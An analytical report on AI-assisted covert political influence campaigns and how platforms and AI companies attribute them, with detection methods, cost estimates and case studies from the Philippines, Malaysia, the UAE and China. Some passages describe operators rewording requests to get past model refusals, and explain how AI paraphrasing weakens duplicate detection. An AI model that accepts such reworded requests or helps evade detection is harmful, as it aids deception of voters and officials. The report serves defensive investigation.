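IntelEye has admitted running accounts that commented on Israel's October 2026 election, so their operator is known. Its co-founder, Maor Sellek, called the work defensive research into how people could misuse poorly protected models. *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026) adds that Sellek conceded the company should have told the platforms. The accounts posted both for and against Benjamin Netanyahu, which fits a test better than a paying client's campaign, although an operator trying to build an audience might also post on both sides. IntelEye was probably its own sponsor (moderate confidence).

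The officials called the Iranian campaign state-backed. The syndicated text of *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026) says the campaign's accounts posed as ordinary Americans in major cities, tagged journalists and politicians, and had nearly 80,000 followers. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published three weeks earlier, almost certainly describes the same network. That network's personas claimed to live in Washington, San Diego and Atlanta, and 79,400 accounts followed them. Meta found "links to actors in Iran", although the operators had connected only through American and Canadian IP addresses.

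Meta did not name the Iranian government. It counted only four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts, too few to need hundreds of agents, though the network may have been larger on other platforms. In the same report, Meta said it had not yet seen agents "deployed extensively at scale" by hostile groups. The public evidence places the operators in Iran (high confidence), but the claims that they are linked to the state and use agents heavily rest on the officials' statements.

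Less is known about the Chinese campaign. The officials said it was state-backed and had tried the same basic approach, but the published reports name no agency or contractor.

The officials traced a second Israeli campaign to a private company. Meta's report describes an Israeli network of 1,259 Facebook and Instagram accounts that may be the same campaign. Its operators ran pages posing as local news outlets, religious groups and activists in countries including France, Togo and Australia. Clusters of automated accounts then used AI to write comments under those pages so that the platform would show the pages to more people. The operators called this arrangement "Mother-Child". Meta judged that the operators were working for hire, probably for several clients, but named no clients.

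This network generated its comments with a commercial AI service, which should have a record of the customer. If it had used an open-weights model, the model's publisher would have no such record.

Using agents may also mean there is no witness like the magician who recorded Steve Kramer's message. An operation that needs one engineer instead of forty writers has fewer people who might talk to a reporter. The sponsor still has to make an agreement with somebody, though, and the Israeli ministry's arrangement with Stoic came to light through that side of the operation.

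### What AI did to one site's output

The best measurement of AI's effect on a real campaign comes from a study of DCWeekly, a Russian-linked website that posed as an American news outlet. For *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues collected the 22,889 articles the site published between April and November 2023. The team included Linvill and Warren, who led the Clemson study of Republican bots.

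Until 20 September the site copied articles almost word for word from outlets such as RT and The Gateway Pundit. It then began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change because the articles stopped closely matching their sources, and because one article published that day included a note that GPT-3 had generated it. Other stray notes showed that the operators had asked for a cynical tone about NATO and had used AI to score stories for importance.

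Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the busier period before that as the baseline to avoid exaggerating the gain. The range of topics also widened, with the average score on a measure of how many subjects an article mixes rising from 0.29 to 0.45.

To test quality, the researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from each period. Both sets persuaded readers. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

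Wack and colleagues could not see the site's budget, and they accept that something else may have changed at the same time. If the number of staff stayed the same, the labour needed for each article fell by about 58%. But copying and pasting already took very little labour. AI gave the operators text that a search engine would not match to its source, with a political slant that the original lacked.

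Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) report similar findings in *Generative Propaganda*, based on interviews with people who make or counter political content in India and Taiwan. AI mainly helped them work across languages and formats and avoid detection. Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious to reduce their legal risk.

### A cost sum

Video used to be the expensive format, but in October 2025 OpenAI's published price for its Sora 2 video model was 10 cents a second, or up to 50 cents for the better version, so a 12-second clip cost between $1.20 and $6.

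Suppose an operator runs 500 accounts for a month, each posting three times a day, for a total of 45,000 posts. A third of the posts also need translating, and the campaign wants 100 short videos. Without AI, staff paid $10 an hour spend two minutes on each post or translation, and each video costs $50. With AI, each post or translation uses about 1,000 tokens (fragments of words) at $1 per million tokens. Accounts cost $1 each, and one in ten works, the rate IntelEye gave for its own accounts. These are round assumptions, chosen to show the proportions.

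| Cost for one month | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 45,000 posts | $15,000 | $45 |
| Translating 15,000 of them | $5,000 | $15 |
| 100 short videos | $5,000 | $120 |
| Supervision (a manager, or an engineer with AI) | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| 5,000 accounts, of which 500 work | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Connections that hide the location | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| **Total** | **$33,500** | **$10,680** |

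With AI, the cost of content falls by 99%, but the total falls by only about two-thirds. Accounts and connections go from a fifth of the budget to three-fifths. If platforms made working accounts twice as expensive, the budget would rise by 15% without AI and by 47% with it.

Platforms often text a code to a phone number before they open an account, which adds to the account's cost. Researchers at the University of Cambridge found that in the year to July 2025, sellers charged an average of 26 cents for this step with an American number, 10 cents with a British one, and $4.93 with one from Japan, where SIM cards are more expensive and harder to buy anonymously. At the Japanese price, verifying the 5,000 accounts would cost more than twice as much as everything else in the AI budget.

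The supply of accounts may be growing. Meta removed about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan. It thinks the owners were storing them until they were old enough to look trustworthy. Meta described them in its chapter on fraud, but sellers could supply such accounts for election campaigns as well as scams.

AI does not supply an audience either. One Russian operation in Meta's report invented a think tank, the "International Burke Institute", whose analysts had AI-generated faces, videos and biographies. It spent $6,400 on advertisements and had about 400 followers, or $16 per follower. Another network, run from France and Spain, spent $21,400 and had about 190,000 followers, or 11 cents per follower. It first attracted people with patriotic advertisements that avoided politics, then added political posts. Both networks used AI, so the difference came from how they approached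 their audiences.

### How researchers find coordinated accounts

When every post has its own wording, a search for duplicates finds little, so researchers compare behaviour. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2021) set out a general method in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*. A common version works like this:

1. List what each account shares, such as links, images or the posts it replies to. To take account of time, treat two shares as the same item only if they fall within the same short period, such as an hour.
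2. Give each item a weight according to its rarity. A usual choice is the logarithm of the total number of accounts divided by the number that shared the item.
3. Compute the similarity of each pair of accounts. Multiply the two accounts' weights for each item they have in common and add up the results. Then divide by the product of the accounts' "lengths", where an account's length is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The answer runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same items in the same proportions).
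4. Connect the pairs above a chosen threshold and look for groups.

Take three accounts, A, B and C, in a collection of 1,000.

| Item shared in the same hour | Accounts that shared it | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election story | 500 | 0.3 | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Football clip | 500 | 0.3 | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Storm warning | 500 | 0.3 | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Article on an obscure site | 10 | 2 | ✓ | ✓ | |
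| Second article on that site | 10 | 2 | ✓ | ✓ | |
| A village bakery's opening hours | 10 | 2 | | | ✓ |

A is more similar to B than to C, even though it has two items in common with B and three with C, because rare items have more weight than popular ones. The two rare items that A and B have in common contribute 2 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 8. A's length is 2.88 and B's is 2.83, so their similarity is 8 ÷ (2.88 × 2.83) = 0.98. The three popular items that A and C have in common contribute only 0.27, and their similarity is 0.05. B and C have nothing in common, so their similarity is 0. With a threshold of 0.9, the method connects only A and B.

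A high score is only a reason to look further, since A and B might both read the same newsletter. Among 1,000 accounts there are 499,500 pairs, so if one innocent pair in a thousand passed the threshold, the method would draw about 500 false connections. Researchers therefore check how similar ordinary users are before setting the threshold, and they trust large groups with several kinds of overlap more than single pairs. Even a correctly identified group shows only that the accounts probably have the same operator.

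### What rewording hides

Suppose that A posts "The new tram line will bankrupt our city" and B posts "Taxpayers can't afford another vanity railway through town". The posts have no words in common, so the similarity of their wording is 0, whereas an exact copy would score 1. Software that compares meaning would match them, but it would also match posts by everyone else who thinks the tram is too expensive. The similarity of 0.98 in the example does not depend on what the accounts wrote, so it stays the same.

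| Signal | If a model rewords every post | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Identical wording | Mostly disappears | Volunteers also paste campaign texts |
| Same argument | Survives | Real supporters make it too |
| Same links or reply targets | Survives | An operator can spread them more thinly |
| Posting times | Survive unless the operator varies them | News and time zones also set people's hours |
| Accounts boosting one another | Survives | Fan groups do this as well |
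| Stray notes from the model | Appear only when a model writes | An operator who reads the output can delete them |
| Logins, phone numbers, payments | Survive | Outsiders cannot see them |

An operator can make accounts less similar by giving each one different links and targets, but then they no longer promote the same thing. The Israeli "Mother-Child" network could not have done this, because its commenting accounts existed to promote a few pages.

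Timing is a less reliable sign of automation than it was. *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, a report by the US contractor Two Six Technologies, analyzed pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X from 2024 to 2026 and found that both kinds had slowed their posting. More of the pro-Russian accounts also went quiet for a long stretch each day, as people do when they sleep.

Models also leave some traces. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) used leaked prompts and repeated passages to show that a model had written the articles in one campaign. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) tested political personas on small models that run on ordinary hardware, and found that a persona's style changed very little from one conversation to another. This helps an operator keep a persona believable, but it might also help an investigator recognise the same persona on a second account.

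Meta reports that every covert network in its August 2026 report used generative AI, and that it found them all through behaviour, technical data and links between accounts. Meta concludes that these methods still work, but the report would not include any network that escaped them.

### Experiments with agents and detectors

In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), Orlando, Ye and colleagues built a simulated social network with language-model agents as its users. In the main version, 10 agents had to promote a candidate and 40 were ordinary users. The 10 had only a common goal in one condition, also knew who their teammates were in another, and met to discuss and vote on a plan in a third.

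The more organised the agents were, the more they repeated one another's themes and amplified one another's posts. Knowing who their teammates were had almost as much effect as planning together, so an operator may not need to write detailed orders. But agents that amplify one another also produce the overlaps that similarity methods measure. The "ordinary users" were language models too, so the experiment cannot show how easily the ten agents would stand out among human users.

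People are poor at detecting AI-written text. Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, asked 2,340 participants in Britain to judge whether a person or a model had written news articles, profiles, posts and replies. The AI text came from 13 models released between 2019 and 2024. For nine of them, participants mistook it for human writing more than half the time. They did so 62% of the time for the best model, Llama 3, and on average were more likely to call its text human than text that people had written. These models are old now. The study also found that newer models tended to vary their wording more, which makes searching for near-duplicates less effective.

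Software that looks at whole accounts does better. Two Six Technologies trained models to pick out covert pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts, with an average precision of 86% and recall of 83%. This means that about 14 of every 100 accounts the models flagged were innocent, and that they missed about 17 of every 100 they should have caught. That is accurate enough for measuring trends, but not for naming a particular person as a fake.

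The company also left out accounts that push a single story and then disappear, and accounts that discuss another country's politics without mentioning Russia, China or Ukraine. The Iranian personas and IntelEye's accounts would have been outside its scope. That scope limits its finding that covert operators are not widely using agents to create accounts. The company counted between 5,000 and 11,000 active accounts for each country in each of the three years, with no clear rise, while the number of posts halved.

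### Whether anyone is persuaded

Sceptics argue that cheap content doesn't solve the main problem for influence campaigns, which is reaching people. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) found little evidence that large disinformation campaigns work, with or without AI, and suggested that distribution may matter more than the quality of the fakes. Later evidence mostly supports this view. Two Six Technologies found that a typical covert account got one like, share or other reaction for every three to 50 posts. At that rate, the 45,000 posts in the cost example would earn between 900 and 15,000 reactions. The Record reported that an earlier Iranian network of about 300 accounts and pages had 41,000 Instagram followers but minimal engagement from real users. Sellek said that IntelEye's agents had little success either.

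AI makes covert posting competitive with open advertising on cost per view, but not much cheaper. The replies Clemson studied got several dozen views each. At 40 views a post, the example network would get 1.8 million views, costing about $6 per thousand with AI and $19 without. An ordinary Facebook advertisement in the United States costs roughly $10 per thousand. Unlike an advertisement, covert posting also lets the sponsor reach readers who think the message comes from their neighbours.

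People who read AI-generated propaganda can be persuaded by it. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, found that 43.5% of Americans who read a GPT-3 article agreed with its main claim, against 24.4% of those who had read nothing. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) cites this as evidence that AI propaganda can shift attitudes directly. But the participants were paid to read the article and answered immediately afterwards, so the result may not apply to someone scrolling past a reply from an account with 24 followers.

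Repetition may matter more than any single post. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* compared identical copies of a false claim with AI rewordings of it. Neither convinced participants as a whole that the claim was true. But the rewordings, unlike the copies, made them more likely to think that many other people believed it, which is the impression a network of fake accounts is meant to create.

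In one field test, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in 2024 and 2025 on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. In their preliminary results, the AI accounts changed people's minds at least three times as often as human commenters did. The researchers dropped their plans to publish after the forum's moderators and Reddit objected. The forum's users had asked for counterarguments, so the same comments would probably be less persuasive elsewhere.

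Averages can also hide the accounts that matter. Each year Two Six Technologies found about 15 pro-Russian accounts with tens of thousands of followers. Their posts averaged 17 to 22 reactions, many from real people, and they wrote much of the material that thousands of other accounts repeated. DiResta wrote in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (October 2026) that AI can improve the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that the campaigns' influence on public opinion remains in question.

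Most agent-run networks probably change few votes (moderate confidence). The evidence of little effect is weaker for campaigns aimed at a handful of people, such as Stoic's replies to members of Congress and the Iranian personas' tagging of journalists. A legislator's aide who sees 50 worried comments from apparent constituents may report them as local opinion, an effect that a count of likes would not measure.

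## Hired firms seen from inside AI companies

When a marketing firm uses a commercial AI model to write posts for its fake accounts, the company that runs the model has a record of some of that work. OpenAI could see Stoic generating comments that Meta saw only after fake accounts had posted them. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have since described other operators who seemed to be working for clients. Their investigators start with a customer's account and try to identify the firm behind it, then whoever hired the firm.

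### Drafts, instructions and client reports

A social network usually finds a campaign after its posts have begun circulating. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), an AI company may find it earlier, while the operators are still choosing targets and writing material. For a ten-word comment praising a president, TikTok has the account that posted it, the time and the connection, while the AI company has the request for several hundred such comments, the themes the customer wanted, and perhaps a sales presentation the customer polished the same afternoon. If the customer also writes software with the model, the company can see the program that controls the accounts.

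How far to trust such a document depends on whom the operator wrote it for. Operators have little reason to misstate the task in a prompt, since a wrong instruction produces the wrong output, although some disguise a request after the model has refused it. A report to a client should identify the client correctly, but the operator has a strong reason to exaggerate the results. A sales pitch is even less reliable, because it may describe services nobody has bought.

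Customers' claims about themselves in prompts also need checking. One ChatGPT user wrote that they worked for China's propaganda department, but OpenAI had no independent evidence of this, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The group of users involved also drafted a performance review of their operation, with timelines and account maintenance tasks, and the steps it described closely matched what the fake accounts did on social media. This is good evidence that these customers ran the network, but it doesn't show who employed them.

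Anthropic had more success tracing three Iranian operations. The operators used VPNs and foreign phone numbers because Anthropic blocks access from Iran, but they repeatedly told the model their locations, institutions and jobs. Some of their documents had an institution's official footer. Investigators could compare these details with public information about the people involved.

An AI company generally cannot see who hired the firm using its model. Its payment records for the subscription may lead to the firm, or only to a reseller or a borrowed card. The company learns the client's name only if the operator types it or uploads a document that contains it, and an operator can ask for 50 posts about electricity prices without doing either.

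The company also cannot see where the text goes once the customer copies it. Investigators then search social media for matching posts and ask other companies for help. In a case involving Russian state media, Anthropic matched one text to a Telegram post with about 2,000 views, but could not tell how much of the outlets' total output had passed through Claude. Operators also spread their work across accounts and AI companies. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to make fake news, and probably used the image descriptions in another company's model. Anthropic found a Kenyan network after OpenAI told it about someone who kept returning to OpenAI's service.

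### Comm&Sense in the Philippines

In June 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts in the Philippines that generated political comments in bulk, in English and Taglish, a mix of English and Tagalog. It called the operation "High Five", partly because the operation ran five TikTok channels.

The customer first gave ChatGPT social media posts about political events, especially those involving President Bongbong Marcos, and asked it to suggest themes for replies. The customer then asked for many comments on each theme, usually ten words or fewer. Dozens of TikTok accounts, typically with no more than ten followers, posted the comments under videos on the five channels. On Facebook, accounts with no friends posted them under mainstream news reports. The comments mostly praised Marcos or criticised Vice-President Sara Duterte. Some referred to her as "Princess Fiona", possibly after the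 character in *Shrek*.

OpenAI wrote that the activity "was connected to" Comm&Sense Inc, a commercial marketing company in the Philippines, but gave no confidence level and did not explain the connection. The published details fit a marketing firm, since the accounts also produced ordinary commercial material, as well as sales pitches and statistics for the comment operation. The account's registration details or a company name on a pitch would be an obvious link, but OpenAI published neither. OpenAI has good reason to be careful when publicly naming a real business, so Comm&Sense probably ran the comments (moderate confidence).

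The published evidence doesn't connect any politician to the work. The firm's pitches described the five channels as promoting Marcos's agenda, but that doesn't show who hired the firm. OpenAI referred only to a "presumed current client", which could have been the president's office, a party, a candidate in the midterm elections that May or a wealthy supporter. The firm may also have had no client yet and made the channels to show to prospective ones. OpenAI thought the pitches were probably meant for future clients too.

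A client who checked the results would not have been impressed. The operation generated only several hundred of the about 23,000 comments on one Facebook news post. None of the comments OpenAI found online got more than single-digit likes, replies or shares. The TikTok channels did better, with 6,000 to 12,000 followers each and more than a million views for at least one video, but the operation's own fake commenting makes those figures doubtful.

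### More than 100 personas for several clients

In spring 2025 Anthropic described an operator who ran fake accounts for paying clients, a business it called "influence-as-a-service". The operator used Claude to run more than 100 personas on Facebook and X. Candid.Technology's *Anthropic's Claude AI exploited to for hundreds of fake political personas* reports that the personas engaged with thousands of legitimate accounts, while Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) puts the number in the tens of thousands.

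Claude wrote the personas' comments and decided when each persona should comment, like or share. Outsiders have to infer such decisions from public posts, using methods like the similarity scores in the previous section. Those methods would probably have worked poorly here, because personas working for different clients had no need to post the same links or reply to the same people. The AI company's records linked all the personas to one customer.

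The existence of clients is inferred from the personas' politics. According to Candid.Technology, the personas supported or undermined European, Iranian, Kenyan and Emirati interests. It is hard to think of one sponsor who would care about all of these, and the apparent motive was money, so the best explanation is that there were several clients (moderate confidence). The number of clients may differ from the number of political lines, because one client might have bought two of them and the operator might have run another as an advertisement. The published reports name neither the operator nor any client, so the public attribution is only to a single unnamed operator.

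In 2026, Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency based in France. The sites looked independent, but the operator had registered them all from France over ten weeks and hosted them behind a single deployment. They published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented journalists. The operator often had Claude rewrite the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences.

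Anthropic could not confirm who had commissioned any of the work, but it thought that one or more of LKM's customers might have a stake in the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda. Some evidence suggests this. The Congo page was at first the most shared in the network, and on 11 September 2025 several sites published almost identical articles about the conflict within three minutes. But only 318 of the 8,913 articles, fewer than 4%, were about the Congo. The rest may have been for other customers, or they may have been filler to make the sites look like real newspapers and rank higher in search results.

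### The Malaysian platform and BBS Bilisim

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had removed an account used to build and run a commercial platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia. Anthropic calls the operator GTG-84005 (GTG stands for "generative threat group"). In its documentation, the operator advertised a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem".

The platform had several parts:

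- **Targeting.** The operator loaded census data, election results and millions of voter records, and used them to profile voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies by race, religion and attitudes to the monarchy, which are sensitive subjects in Malaysian politics.
- **Accounts.** Software managed about 1,000 fake accounts on X. It "warmed up" each account, making it look like a real user's for a while before putting it to work, and regularly renewed its cookies and IP address.
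- **News.** A site called Malaysia Pulse, whose domain dates from 10 May 2026, published rewritten articles under invented bylines. Some came from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets, and the operator removed any mention of the source.
- **Dossiers.** The operator produced files of made-up allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society organisations.

The figure of 222 constituencies describes the targeting data and does not mean that the fake accounts posed as voters from each one. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two of six on the Breakout Scale, a standard measure of how far a campaign spreads, because the material appeared on several platforms but did not reach real communities.

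Anthropic found "clear links" to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that it said sold access to the platform. The wording is firm but isn't a confidence level, and the published case description does not list the individual links. It does list the operator's domains, hosting addresses and code repositories, which other investigators could use to look for the owners' names.

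The next day, the company posted a statement on LinkedIn denying any "involvement, knowledge, or approval", according to Malaysiakini's *Istanbul tech firm rejects claims it abused Claude AI* (2026). It said it was reviewing whether anyone, perhaps a person previously associated with the company, had used its name or digital assets without its knowledge, and that it would file a criminal complaint once it had concrete findings. Turkey's trade register lists Türker Batuhan Sarı and Bedri Sarı as the company's equal owners.

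DonanımHaber's *Anthropic'ten Türk şirketine seçim manipülasyonu suçlaması* reports that the accused company blamed a similarity of names, and 12punto's *Anthropic'ten Türkiye bağlantılı seçim manipülasyonu iddiası* (2026) attributes a denial to "BBS Teknoloji". These statements may come from two different firms, because a company that merely had a similar name would not need to ask whether a former associate had misused its assets.

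Someone with access to BBS Bilisim's name or systems very probably ran the platform. It is less certain that the company approved it (moderate confidence). The company's defence is roughly that a former employee kept using its accounts and documents, and Anthropic's records would look much the same if that were true.

### Who wanted a million views for the prime minister

Anthropic did not name a buyer, but the records contain three clues. The operator asked for a million artificial views on the account of Malaysia's sitting prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim. A dashboard recorded views and likes in the millions for a senior government official's account. The operator also sought a contract with the country's communications regulator, the MCMC, but Anthropic found no evidence that it got one.

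All three point towards the government side, as does the dossier on an opposition politician, but none of this shows that anyone in government ordered or paid for the work. An operator who wanted a government contract might well promote the prime minister first and present the result as a demonstration. The dashboard's figures came from the operator's own software, and Anthropic could not verify them. A seller has good reason to inflate such figures. An order form, or a message from a client asking for the million views, would be far better evidence than the request to the model.

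On 11 September the regulator said that the matters described were not part of its functions or mandate and that it had taken no part in any such activity or dealings (Haizan 2026, *Laporan Anthropic*). The denial is consistent with Anthropic's findings, since a firm can pursue a contract by sending proposals and never get a reply. The regulator could make its denial easier to check by publishing any proposal it received.

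The Malaysian politician Azalina Othman Said asked early on who was behind the operation, who had financed it and whose interests it served, according to Malaysiakini's *Azalina urges fair probe after Anthropic exposes Malaysia influence operation* (2026). Barisan Nasional, an alliance within the governing coalition, called for a joint investigation, The Straits Times reports in *AI influence operation targeting voters a threat to Malaysia, says MCA* (2026). In October an opposition MP, Wan Saiful Wan Jan, raised the matter in parliament. Sheik Mazrul (2026), in *Amirudin dodges call for Anwar to address fake social media support allegations*, reports that a vice-president of Prime Minister Anwar's party declined to say whether Anwar should respond, and said any explanation was up to the parties involved.

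The regulator responsible for the investigation was the same one whose business the operator had sought. On 17 November, the communications ministry told parliament in a written answer that the regulator was asking Anthropic for details to establish who was behind the operation (Vila Camino, 2026, *Malasia pide explicaciones a Anthropic por el presunto uso de su IA*). Six days later, the deputy minister, Teo Nie Ching, said there had been no progress because Anthropic had not yet replied (Morden, 2026, *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response*). Wan Saiful complained that she had given an identical answer on 11 November.

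Anthropic could hand over the customer's registration details, the documents and the list of X accounts, but these may not name a client. A foreign regulator also usually has to go through the US authorities to compel an American company to release customer data. The client's name, if there was one, is more likely to be in BBS Bilisim's bank records in Istanbul. Turkish prosecutors could demand those records, and the company's promised criminal complaint would give them a reason to.

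### Officials of the United Arab Emirates

Anthropic named a sponsor in the case it labels GTG-84002. One person used a single Claude account to run a long campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement that the United Arab Emirates has banned as a terrorist organisation. The operator kept an AI persona called "Deadshot" on a private platform. Its file of standing instructions opened hundreds of sessions with the same mission, "a coordinated transatlantic and regional operation to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally".

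About 300 fake influencer accounts spread the message on social media. On 4 June 2026, for example, accounts on X posted almost identical graphics linking the Sudanese branch of the Brotherhood to instability in the region. The rest of the campaign targeted a much smaller audience. The operator copied the identity of a real Swiss organisation to create a front, and published human rights reports under the front's name. The operator also profiled 18 members of the European Parliament and prepared files on United Nations experts who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan's war.

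For the 62nd session of the UN Human Rights Council, the operator wrote testimony for two people to deliver, with instructions that neither speech should mention the UAE. It's unclear whether they delivered it. In its summary of trends, Anthropic refers to ghost-written testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but in the case description it says it cannot confirm that any testimony reached its intended audience. The council's public sessions are webcast, so anyone with the drafts could compare them with the speeches.

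Anthropic linked the campaign to UAE government officials "with high confidence". It mainly cited standing instructions that named senior UAE officials as the intended recipients of the work, and several documents that were ready for delivery to them. Anthropic also found that the operator had funded the network of 300 accounts, which an internal report praised for its apparent "independence".

These are better clues than those in the Malaysian case, because the operator wrote the instructions to make a tool work, not to win a customer, and had no obvious reason to put false names in them. But the intended reader of a report may not have ordered it. A consultant might prepare briefings for officials in the hope of being hired. That is less likely here because few people would pay for 300 accounts just to impress a possible client, although a private backer could have paid. Evidence of a payment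 or an order from an official to the operator is still missing.

Anthropic's heading calls the operation "UAE-directed", which would be close to a state order on Healey's scale of state involvement, but the company reports only a link to officials. The campaign probably served UAE officials who knew about it (moderate to high confidence), but it is less clear that they directed it. Anthropic did not name any official or agency, or say whether the operator was a civil servant, a contractor or an employee of a hired firm.

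### How far each attribution went

| Case | Furthest point reached | Confidence the AI company stated | Buyer named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines, 2025 | Operator: Comm&Sense | None; "connected to" | No, only a "presumed" client |
| More than 100 personas, 2025 | One operator, not publicly named | None for any named party | No; several clients inferred from their politics |
| Malaysia, 2026 | Operator: BBS Bilisim, which denies it | None; "clear links" | No, though the operator sought a state contract |
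| UAE, 2026 | Sponsor: government officials | High | The government, but no individual or agency |

The difference probably comes from the kind of work. The UAE operator was writing briefings for particular officials, so its instructions naturally included their names. A firm that sells comments or views needs to tell the model only the subject, tone and quantity.

### Telling campaign work from covert work

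Political campaigns legitimately ask AI models for much of what these operators asked for. Anthropic defines influence operations as attempts to manipulate public discussion with the intent to deceive, distort or covertly influence people, typically while hiding who is behind them. That definition depends on purpose, which is seldom clear from a single request.

| Request | Open use | Covert use |
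|---|---|---|
| 50 short posts on one theme | Supporters pick one and post it under their own names | In Kenya, an operator had them written to look like spontaneous public opinion |
| Voter data by constituency | A party decides where to send canvassers | In Malaysia, an operator looked for racial and religious grievances to exploit |
| A file on an opponent | Researchers list votes and speeches, with sources | In Malaysia, an operator invented the allegations |
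| Testimony for a hearing | An assistant edits what the witness wants to say | In the UAE case, an operator wrote it and kept the sponsor out |
| A news story in a new style | A party puts it in a newsletter with its name on it | LKM published it under an invented reporter's name |

The same text could appear in either column. The columns differ in who appears to be speaking, whether that person exists and agrees, and whether the sponsor's name has been left out on purpose. A rough test is whether the work would still serve its purpose with the sponsor's name on it. A canvassing plan would, but a thousand accounts posing as ordinary Malaysians would not.

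The test is too strict for people who hide for their own safety, such as a dissident who writes under a false name to avoid arrest. Anthropic also acted against a network linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition movement. The network might have claimed that excuse, but its operators went well beyond using false names. They had the model study some 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then impersonate him in conversations with his contacts.

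Investigators therefore look for requests that have few innocent explanations, so code and standing instructions are more useful to them than the political text itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 customers ask a model for batches of short political posts, and 100 of them run fake accounts. A filter that catches 90% of the covert customers but also 5% of the honest ones flags 90 covert customers and 495 honest ones, so fewer than one in six of the flagged customers has done anything wrong. Now suppose the company instead looks for customers who also write software to warm up accounts and rotate their IP addresses. If 60% of covert customers and 0.1% of honest ones do this, the company flags 60 covert customers and about 10 honest ones. It misses more covert customers, but about six in seven of the customers it flags run fake accounts.

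Operators can offer innocent explanations for even these signs. The Malaysian platform posed as a tool for cyber intelligence and countering disinformation, much as IntelEye called its own fake accounts defensive research. Real defenders do sometimes build fake accounts to study how platforms detect them. But they have less use for a setting that controls how many artificial views each politician receives, which the Malaysian platform had, so details in the code can help distinguish defensive research from influence work.

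Another difficulty is that the same firm often does both political work and ordinary marketing. The Kenyan operator used one template, with a link in every fifth post, for both retail brands and politics. Accounts alleged to be Comm&Sense's also produced ordinary marketing material. Banning a whole organisation, as Anthropic did with LKM, also stops its legitimate work, and the clients for that work may never learn why.

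A covert campaign can also be legal. The 500 personas in the earlier American example would probably break no federal disclosure rule, but they would break Anthropic's ban on coordinated inauthentic behaviour. A company can therefore close an account without deciding whether the customer committed an offence. Its mistakes may go unnoticed because outsiders cannot inspect the conversations. A political customer may also reasonably worry about an AI company reading its strategy.

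Models sometimes refuse a request, but operators negotiate. In the Malaysian case, Claude identified one dossier as material for political defamation and refused to continue. It also objected to language that openly described a psychological operation. The operator then proposed milder wording and kept working towards the same result. An investigator who saw one of the milder requests without the earlier refusal might have taken it for ordinary campaign work.

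Investigators who stop a campaign at the drafting stage have less evidence of deception. A customer who orders 50 posts in the voices of 50 citizens may intend to post them from fake accounts, test them on a focus group or throw them away. Anthropic could be sure about the Kenyan posts partly because its investigators found a cluster of fake accounts on X already praising the same minister.

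## What OpenAI's 2026 misuse reports say about sponsors

Anthropic linked one campaign to officials of the United Arab Emirates because the operator's instructions named them as readers of the work. OpenAI found similar documents in 2026, when customers in China and Russia used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. Four of its misuse reports published between February and October describe nine covert influence operations. OpenAI could usually tell which country the operators were in, but seldom who employed them.

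### The Chinese police user

In February, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) described a banned account linked to "an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement". In mid-October 2025, this person had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia and soon became Japan's prime minister. The plan included hostile comments, complaints to politicians from email accounts posing as foreign residents, and posts stirring up anger about American tariffs. The model refused. At the end of the month, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

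The status report mentioned a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI's investigators searched for it and found a few posts on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv, the earliest from late October. A YouTube channel created on 27 October also used it, and none of the channel's videos about Takaichi had more than four views. Since hardly anyone had seen the hashtag, the user very probably knew about it from inside the operation.

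Other matches are weaker because the facts were already public. The user described a fake obituary and gravestone photographs meant to convince people that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, but Voice of America had reported on that hoax in 2023. The user also described a website that exposed dissidents' personal details, but OpenAI had publicised that website in 2024.

The user claimed that 300 people in one province worked on such operations, and that one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or 0.3%, got more than 300 shares or comments. An official has little reason to invent such a poor result, but might well exaggerate the number of staff. OpenAI said it could not prove or disprove all the claims. Checking some would require the platforms' data, and others concerned offline acts, such as operators supposedly posing as US immigration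 officials to frighten a dissident.

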